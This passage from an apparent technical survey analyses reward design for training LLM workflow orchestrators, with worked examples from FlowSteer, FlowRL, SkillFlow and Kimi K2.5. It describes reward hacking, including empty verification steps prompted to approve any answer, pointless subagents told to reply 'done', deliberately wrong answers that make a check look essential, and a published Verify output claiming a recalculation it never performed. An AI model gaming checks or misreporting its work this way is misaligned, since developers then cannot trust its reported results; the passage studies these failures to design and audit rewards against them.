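With the repetition penalty, the varied workflow scores higher than the repetitive one, but the single role still scores highest. This is partly intentional, since Lin and colleagues think a good workflow should be as short as possible. To discourage workflows that are too short, they set a minimum length and deduct from the reward for each missing role. If the minimum were three roles, the deduction would have to exceed 6 per missing role for the three-role workflow to outscore the single role. The system also removes the option to finish before any role has run.

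A reward for using more distinct roles would also have rewarded useless ones. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues added a Researcher role whose description sounded helpful but which contributed little or got in the way. By the end of the experiment, its score was −1.484, while the useful roles typically scored above 5. PriorDynaFlow therefore learned to avoid the role, even though including it would have made its workflows more varied.

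On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the system's workflows had between 2 and 11 steps, so the penalties didn't reduce them all to a single step. But Lin and colleagues didn't test the system without the penalties or the minimum length, so their results show good accuracy on pipelines but not which part of the reward, if any, prevented shortcuts.

### Comparing separate attempts

Differences between attempts also make it more likely that at least one succeeds. Suppose two models each solve 60% of tasks on average. The first always solves the same 60%, so five attempts at each task are no better than one. The second has a 60% chance on every attempt at every task, so at least one of its five attempts succeeds about 99% of the time. The second model also gives GRPO a more useful training signal, because its groups usually contain both right and wrong answers.

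Rewarding such differences requires a rule for when two attempts count as different. Comparing their lists of operators is simple, but it would miss the difference between two workflows that use the same operators to carry out different plans. Comparing their wording would count every rephrasing as a new approach. Another language model can judge whether the attempts use different methods, but it may be wrong.

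Suppose the software can recognize when rollouts use the same workflow, and it divides the reward for a correct answer equally among the correct rollouts that share a workflow. In a group of four correct rollouts, three use Programmer alone and one uses Plan, Programmer, Verify and Format.

| Workflow | Answer-only reward | Advantage | Shared reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer (each of three rollouts) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | −0.58 |
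| Plan, Programmer, Verify, Format | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |

Training would now make the longer workflow more likely. But if three rollouts had used the longer workflow and one had used Programmer alone, the same rule would favour Programmer. A reward for differences between rollouts therefore favours whichever correct approach is rarer, whether it is thorough or a shortcut. It can keep an orchestrator from abandoning long workflows before it learns to use them well, but it can't make them the norm.

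### Sampling in proportion to reward

Maximizing the average reward does nothing to stop a model from drifting towards one of two equally good workflows. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, replace this goal with a target distribution in which every solution keeps a share of the probability that depends on its reward. For a question $x$ and a solution $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, the target is

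$$
p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}
$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. Two solutions with the same reward get the same probability. (Strictly speaking, the probability is proportional to an exponential of the reward, not to the reward itself.)

Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model $\pi$ and this target. Writing out the divergence with natural logarithms gives

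$$
\mathbb D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,p^*]=-H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi[r]+\log Z(x)
$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the divergence means increasing $\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi[r]+H(\pi)$, the average reward plus an entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning has long used entropy bonuses, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues argue that adding one to a reward-maximizing method has little effect when responses are longer than 8,000 tokens, so they match a distribution instead.

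They also multiply the target by the probabilities of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This limits what the method could do about shortcuts. Suppose an untrained orchestrator uses Programmer alone nine times as often as a full workflow, and both always give the right answer. The target keeps the ratio at nine to one, which preserves the full workflow but doesn't make it more common.

Nobody can list every possible solution to compute $Z(x)$, so a small network learns to estimate it, and training minimizes a squared error:

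$$
\mathcal L=w\left(\log Z(x)+\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)-\beta\,\hat r-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)^2
$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the solution, $\hat r$ is the GRPO advantage, and $w$ corrects for rollouts from an older copy of the model. Without the divisions by $|y|$, the error is zero when the model matches the target.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues added those divisions because long responses made training unstable, but they change the target. Setting the error to zero gives

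$$
\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\exp\Big(|y|\big(\beta\,\hat r-\log Z(x)\big)\Big)
$$

Length now multiplies the effect of the reward. With $\beta=15$, the value used in the paper, a difference of only 0.01 in $\hat r$ between two 1,000-token solutions would make one $e^{150}$ times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely under the original model. Solutions of equal length and equal reward keep their original proportions, so the method can preserve several correct approaches, but it favours high rewards far more sharply than the original formula implies. The update also divides each token's contribution by the length of the response, as standard GRPO does, so it may have the same bias towards short correct answers.

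Accuracy improves substantially in mathematics and less in code. The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 models, and the code figures are for a different model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Mathematics, 32 billion parameters | Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.68% | 23.02% | 30.68% |
| GRPO | 38.34% | 32.48% | 32.75% |
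| PPO | 43.25% | 31.98% | 35.10% |
| FlowRL | 48.39% | 35.63% | 37.43% |

The paper's headline gains of about 10 points over GRPO and 5 over PPO apply only to the larger model. FlowRL also did worse on some tests. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 54.53% with FlowRL and 64.53% with GRPO.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues measured diversity by having GPT-4o-mini judge the solutions each trained model gave to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, the next best. They also compared two attempts at a problem about boxes with a given surface area and volume. The GRPO model applied the same inequality three times and got stuck. The FlowRL model assumed that two sides were equal, derived a cubic equation and solved it. This example shows less repetition within one solution, which isn't the same as greater variety between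 solutions.

All of these experiments used single answers to mathematics and coding questions, not pipelines. They found higher accuracy and more varied solutions, but didn't test whether the variety caused the higher accuracy or whether the model took fewer shortcuts.

### Strategy collapse in orchestration

*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with FlowSteer, applies a similar method to a pipeline. The method is meant to prevent *strategy collapse*, in which an orchestrator settles on one way of working and loses others that are just as good. A collapsed orchestrator may do well until one of its tools changes, and then it has no other strategy to use.

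SkillFlow trains a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator that works with a fixed executor. At each step, the orchestrator can use a *skill* (a short piece of advice from a library), take an action, or accept the current result and finish. The aim is to make the probability of a rollout $\tau$ proportional to

$$
\big(R(\tau)+\varepsilon\big)^{\beta}
$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the probability of failed rollouts above zero. Suppose there are only two possible rollouts, worth 0.8 and 0.7, and ignore $\varepsilon$. Maximizing reward would mean always choosing the first. With $\beta=1$, the orchestrator would choose it 53% of the time, and with $\beta=10$, 79% of the time.

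With $\beta=1$, this variety lowers the average reward from 0.8 to about 0.75. But if a change to a tool lowered the first rollout's reward to 0.5, the mixture would still average about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for an orchestrator that used only the first approach.

The training loss adds a second set of probabilities, the *backward policy* $P_\phi$. It estimates how likely each action was, given the history before it and the result that followed. For a rollout with $T$ steps, the loss is

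$$
\mathcal L=\left(\frac{1}{T}\left[\log Z+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t)-\beta\log\big(R(\tau)+\varepsilon\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\phi(a_t)\right]\right)^2
$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the orchestrator's probability for its action at step $t$. If $\pi(a_t)$ and $P_\phi(a_t)$ are very different, seeing the result changed the assessment of that action. SkillFlow uses this as a sign of which steps mattered, and also to decide which skills to add, revise or remove.

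Zhang, Shen and colleagues say that this loss makes sampling proportional to reward, but that doesn't quite follow. When the loss is zero,

$$
\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t)=\frac{\big(R(\tau)+\varepsilon\big)^\beta}{Z}\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\phi(a_t)
$$

Two rollouts with the same reward are therefore equally likely only if the backward policy also gives them the same total probability. In the standard theory, the backward policy gives the probability that a state was reached from a particular earlier state. Each history in SkillFlow has only one possible predecessor, so this probability would be 1 and the term would disappear. But SkillFlow learns the backward probability, which doesn't have to equal 1, and training could make it favour one successful strategy over another.

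The method still performed well. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested it on 14 benchmarks, including question answering, coding, online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The last column is the unweighted average of the 14 main scores.

| Version | AIME 2026 | WebShop | ALFWorld (household tasks) | Average of 14 |
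|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SkillFlow | 70.00% | 93.75% | 96.09% | 82.5% |
| Without the backward policy | 53.33% | 80.47% | 88.28% | 73.2% |
| GRPO in place of SkillFlow's loss | 53.33% | 82.03% | 82.81% | 71.2% |

Knowing which steps mattered may explain at least as much of the improvement as keeping several strategies, although Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute the losses under GRPO mainly to strategy collapse. In the middle row, removing only the backward policy lowers performance by 9.3 points, compared with 11.2 for switching to GRPO. On WebShop, removing it lowers performance more than the switch does.

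In a more direct test, each system attempted each task five times. The GRPO-style methods had low diversity, and the share of tasks they solved at least once reached a ceiling. SkillFlow had higher diversity and solved more tasks. This is consistent with SkillFlow keeping several useful strategies, but the systems also differ in other ways.

SkillFlow also did better than FlowSteer, which scored 63.33% on AIME 2026 and 82.81% on ALFWorld. This comparison doesn't show whether varied strategies are better than required structure, because SkillFlow also has a growing library of skills and assigns credit differently.

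SkillFlow's effect on early stopping is less clear. Its reward, like an answer-only reward, doesn't favour checking a correct result over accepting it at once. If the orchestrator already checks some of its answers, SkillFlow may preserve that behaviour where GRPO would gradually remove it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues report accuracy, diversity and cost, but not how often the orchestrator accepts a result too soon.

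## Can structure and diversity rewards be gamed, and what do they cost on easy tasks?

FlowSteer's structural reward depends on whether a workflow contains a verification step, not on whether that step ever finds a mistake. An orchestrator could learn to add steps that earn the reward without helping to solve the task, which would replace one form of reward hacking with another. Genuine extra steps also add time and expense, and they may not improve the answer on easy tasks.

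### A workflow that passes every check

In the later version of *FlowSteer*, Zhang and colleagues reward a correct answer only if the workflow passes four checks. It must contain a verification operator (Test, Review or Verify), end with Format, use at least three different operators, and include a control structure (parallel branches, a condition or a loop). A workflow that fails any check gets a negative reward, even if its answer is right.

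This workflow for the pencil problem passes all four:

1. Programmer computes 336 − 279 = 57.
2. Verify runs with the prompt "Reply that the answer above is correct."
3. A conditional branch runs Programmer again if Verify rejects the answer, which never happens.
4. Format outputs "57".

The orchestrator writes the prompts itself, and none of the checks covers their content. The workflow is exactly as accurate as Programmer alone.

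However, this empty check earns more reward than a real one only when the real one does harm. In an invented example, a real check rejects half of all wrong answers and 5% of right ones. After a rejection, Programmer's second attempt is right 60% of the time on hard tasks and 80% on easy ones.

| Tasks | Accuracy with the empty check | Accuracy with the real check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 70.8% |
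| Easy | 98% | 97.8% |

On hard tasks, the answer reward encourages the orchestrator to write a real check, but easy tasks produce so few mistakes that the check's false alarms do slightly more harm than the check does good.

A published FlowSteer example shows how weak a passing verification step can be. The task used coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents and asked for how many amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents you get the fewest possible coins by always taking the largest coin that fits. The Programmer step wrote code and got 610, which is correct. The Verify step received this number in its prompt and tested five amounts. For 100 cents, it listed ten 10-cent coins as the best solution, even though it also listed a solution with four 25-cent coins. It made the same mistake for 1,000 cents. Its output stated that an independent recalculation had confirmed 610, but included no such recalculation, and rated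 confidence as high. The weak check did no harm here because the answer was right, and one example can't show how common such checks are.

### Rewards for launching agents

The clearest documented case of gaming a structural reward is launching agents that serve no purpose. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that can split a task among several subagents working in parallel. The subagents are fixed copies from earlier in training, so only the orchestrator learns.

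Moonshot's researchers wanted to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything with a single agent. They therefore rewarded it for launching subagents. But this reward encourages *spurious parallelism*, which means launching many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The researchers call this reward hacking, and they added another reward to counter it:

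$$
r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}
$$

Here $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards launching subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the rate at which they finish their subtasks, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the whole task. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so that the final orchestrator is optimized for the task itself.

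To see what $r_{\text{finish}}$ can and can't prevent, suppose both weights are 0.3 and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is 1 for any orchestrator that launches at least four subagents.

| Behaviour | $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | $r_{\text{finish}}$ | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launches ten subagents, none of which finish | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Launches four with real subtasks, three of which finish | 1 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
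| Launches four and tells each to reply "done" | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Rewarding completed subtasks makes impossible subtasks less attractive, but pointless ones are the easiest of all to complete.

*Kimi K2.5* also limits the time a rollout can take, measured in *critical steps*:

$$
\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)
$$

At each stage $t$, this adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent. An agent working alone on a task that needs 12 searches takes 12 steps. If the orchestrator instead uses one step to launch three subagents with four searches each, the total is 5. If one subagent gets ten searches and the others get one each, the total is 11. The limit therefore encourages an even division of work. It doesn't discourage waste, because adding ten subagents that each take one useless step would leave the total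 at 5.

On tasks that involve searching widely for many items, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that were right with the share of right items that were found, from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results show that the trained swarm was useful. But they don't include a comparison with a swarm trained without the extra rewards, so they don't show how much spurious parallelism there would have been or how well $r_{\text{finish}}$ prevented it.

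*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the same failure as "pseudo-parallelism". It also warns against using a verifier from the same model family as the model being trained, because the two can drift together until the verifier's reward carries no information. FlowSteer avoids this drift by keeping its executor fixed, but the same executor both solves the problem and checks the solution, so it may miss its own errors.

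### Phasing out the extra rewards

Once $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ reach zero, creating pointless subagents no longer adds reward. It doesn't necessarily reduce reward either, so an orchestrator that learned to create them early in training may keep doing so.

With standard GRPO, the phase-out would also be less gradual than it looks. If every rollout in a group succeeds but only some earn the bonus, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size, as it does for a small step penalty. The bonus therefore keeps nearly its full effect until it is almost exactly zero.

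*SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as orchestrators, measuring how many subagents they run at once on average and how much time this parallelism saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. These results are consistent with Kimi K2.5 having a tendency, left over from training, to launch too many agents. But they can't be traced to Moonshot's rewards, because the benchmark tested finished models and a Qwen3.5 model also ran unusually many subagents.

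### A useless third tool

Yuan and colleagues balance ParaManager's diversity reward with an efficiency reward, which is the average of a score for rollout length and a score for tool cost. Each score is 1 up to a target, then falls linearly to 0 at twice the target.

Suppose a rollout uses two tools and is exactly at its length and cost targets. Adding a useless third tool earns 0.5 from the diversity reward. If the tool makes the rollout 20% longer and 20% more expensive, the efficiency reward falls by 0.2, so the orchestrator still gains 0.3. It stops gaining only if the tool adds 50% to both length and cost. If the rollout is well below both targets, adding the tool doesn't reduce the efficiency reward at all.

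The incentive is limited because a rollout with three tools and enough parallel calls already earns the full diversity reward. The efficiency reward therefore discourages heavy padding but doesn't rule out redundant tool use.

### Testing whether a step matters

One way to find useless steps is to delete a step, rerun the rest of the workflow, and see whether the answer changes. The table shows invented results for 2,000 tasks.

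| Deleted step | Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right | Net contribution of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Verify | 90 | 50 | 40 tasks |
| Empty Verify | 0 | 0 | 0 tasks |
| Format | 300 | 0 | 300 tasks |

The real check changes 140 results but adds a net of only 40 correct answers, or two percentage points, because it also makes some right answers wrong. Formatting involves no reasoning, but it greatly affects the score because the grader can't match a long answer.

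The test needs many tasks. With 200 tasks and the same rates, deleting the real check would make nine right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. If the check made no difference on average, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time. For a split of 90 to 50, the chance is about 0.1%.

Randomness in the executor can also change answers, and running the full workflow twice shows how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues set their training executor's temperature to zero, which removes most of this variation. If two good checks catch the same mistakes, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look useless unless researchers also delete them together.

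Using the result of this test as a reward would require many extra runs. FlowSteer's training used 36 rollouts per step for 300 steps, or 10,800 in total. If each workflow had four operators, deleting each one in turn would add 43,200 runs. Deleting one random operator per rollout would add only 10,800.

An orchestrator could also game the reward by telling Programmer to give a wrong answer and Verify to replace it with the right one. Deleting Verify would then make the final answer wrong, so the step would look essential. More generally, such a reward favours fragile workflows over those with a sensible backup. The deletion test is probably more useful for auditing an orchestrator after training, because the orchestrator has had no chance to learn to exploit it.

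The closest published data come from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues removed the verification operators from FlowSteer's library. The results below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Dataset | All operators | No verification operators |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 81.25% | 70.31% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 92.96% | 86.72% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 96.09% | 94.53% |
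| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 78.12% | 78.12% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 79.69% | 79.69% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 54.69% | 54.69% |

Verification clearly helped with competition mathematics and programming, but made no net difference on three of the four question-answering datasets. The orchestrator can build a different workflow when an operator is missing, so this isn't quite the same as deleting the verification step from a fixed workflow. Even so, it suggests that the structural reward requires a verification step on many questions that don't benefit from one.

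### What the checks cost on easy questions

Zhang and colleagues argue that their control-structure check doesn't force branches into workflows that don't need them. They say the check only guides exploration during training, and the trained orchestrator still builds plain sequences for simple questions. In their example, the question is which school fund a Chicago arena belongs to. Custom, a general-purpose operator, finds the answer, Review approves it and Format shortens it. The workflow takes seven turns and has no branch.

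One example is weak evidence, but the average number of turns supports the same conclusion. A plain sequence of three operators takes seven turns. FlowSteer averaged 6.82 turns on TriviaQA, 7.02 on SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) and 7.05 on Natural Questions, which leaves little room for branches or loops. It averaged 12.37 turns on the 2025 AIME and 15.58 on APPS, a set of harder programming problems.

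The trained orchestrator also doesn't always satisfy all four checks. Each of the four workflows that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail fails one check. Two have no control structure, and the other two don't end with Format. Under the published reward formula, all four would have earned a negative reward in training despite their correct answers. The training settings require a control structure only on tasks that benefit from one, which may explain the two workflows that lack it.

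The claim that the check merely guides exploration is harder to reconcile with what happened when Zhang and colleagues trained FlowSteer without it.

| Method | Average score on 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| One fixed workflow | 63.08% |
| Choosing among ready-made templates | 63.53% |
| FlowSteer without the control-structure check | 64.21% |
| Full FlowSteer | 72.37% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that FlowSteer still does better than the fixed workflow when the check is removed. But its lead shrinks from 9.3 points to 1.1, a loss of almost 90%. This suggests that the check is more than guidance, since the orchestrator learns little without it.

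Another of their experiments suggests that the check may not account for all of this improvement. Removing the entire structural reward lowered the score on SQuAD v2 from 78.12% to 75.00%, while removing only the control-structure check lowered it to 58.59%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, the score fell from 58.59% to 46.09% without the structural reward and to 36.72% without the check. It is odd that removing part of the reward lowered these scores more than removing all of it, though on MATH removing all of it lowered the score more. Zhang and colleagues report no error bars, and differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. The check probably helps, but 8.2 points is an unreliable estimate of how much.

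However much the check contributes, FlowSteer's workflows use many more model calls than a direct answer. The last column of this table shows the extra calls divided by the gain in accuracy, assuming GPT-4o-mini alone answers in one call.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini alone | With FlowSteer | Calls per question | Extra calls per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 47.66% | 78.12% | 9.95 | 29 |
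| MATH | 60.94% | 81.25% | 13.59 | 62 |
| TriviaQA | 71.09% | 79.69% | 9.40 | 98 |
| APPS | 40.62% | 49.21% | 28.33 | 318 |
| GSM8K | 92.97% | 96.09% | 11.95 | 351 |

On GSM8K, twelve calls per problem gain only four more correct answers in 128, because GPT-4o-mini already solves almost all the problems. The gain per call is nearly as small on APPS, although it is one of the harder datasets. Extra structure is most useful where both the model often fails and the added steps can help correct the failures. Calls also vary in length, so these figures are only a rough guide to the compute used.

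FlowSteer used 7,096 tokens per mathematics problem, compared with 9,997 for a version that ran a fixed workflow and 10,686 for one that designed the whole workflow at once.

An orchestrator can save money by answering easy questions itself, as Workflow-R1 does. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced that system, it matched FlowSteer's 96.09% on GSM8K but scored lower than FlowSteer on the other eleven datasets. They say it tended to answer too early on complex tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that premature termination affects workflow-building models. However, it comes from the developers of a competing system, and they don't report how often it happened.

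### When several agents beat one

A fair comparison gives a single agent the same computing budget as the whole workflow. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the single agent did better on ordinary document benchmarks and the workflow did better on harder, bundled tasks.

Moonshot's researchers also wrote training problems that a single agent, working one step at a time, would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. The reported speed-up of up to 4.5 times is a reduction in waiting time, and many subagents running at once may use more computation in total than a single agent.

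Together with the verification results, this suggests that extra structure is worth adding when a task splits into independent parts and is too large for one agent, or when a check can catch real mistakes, for example by running code against tests. Simple factual questions usually meet neither condition.

Most published comparisons don't show whether the structure itself causes the improvement. FlowSteer's main baseline is a direct answer from GPT-4o-mini, while FlowSteer makes about ten calls or more. A fairer baseline would be the most common answer from nine GPT-4o-mini attempts. If each attempt were independently right 70% of the time, a majority of the nine would be right about 90% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice because real attempts aren't independent. When a model lacks a fact, it often repeats the same wrong answer. Still, a workflow should beat this baseline before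 its designers attribute its gains to planning and checking.

### Does more exploration find more exploits?

A model that tries more approaches is more likely to find a flaw in the grader. Suppose one rollout in 20,000 exploits such a flaw by chance. Over 10,800 rollouts, the number used in FlowSteer's training, the probability of at least one exploit is about 42%. If a diversity reward made such rollouts five times as common, the probability would be about 93%.

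How often a model uses an exploit it has found depends on the training method. Suppose there are only two possible rollouts, a cheating one that scores 1 and an honest one that scores 0.6. A model that maximizes reward would learn to always cheat. Under SkillFlow's rule of sampling in proportion to reward raised to the power $\beta$, it would cheat 62.5% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.4% of the time with $\beta=10$. Diversity could therefore make an exploit easier to find but also keep the model from always using it, provided that the method doesn't favour high rewards too strongly.

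There is little direct evidence for either effect. Moonshot rewarded launching subagents to encourage exploration, but this created an incentive for spurious parallelism. Such parallelism games the exploration reward itself rather than exploiting a flaw in the answer grader that exploration uncovered. Exploits also appear without any such reward. For example, the bug-fixing agent trained by Sun and colleagues learned to repeat the same text search until it ran out of turns. The FlowRL and SkillFlow experiments measured accuracy and variety, not exploits. A proper test would plant a known flaw in a grader, train the same orchestrator with and without a diversity reward, and record how soon each version found the flaw and how often it used it afterwards.
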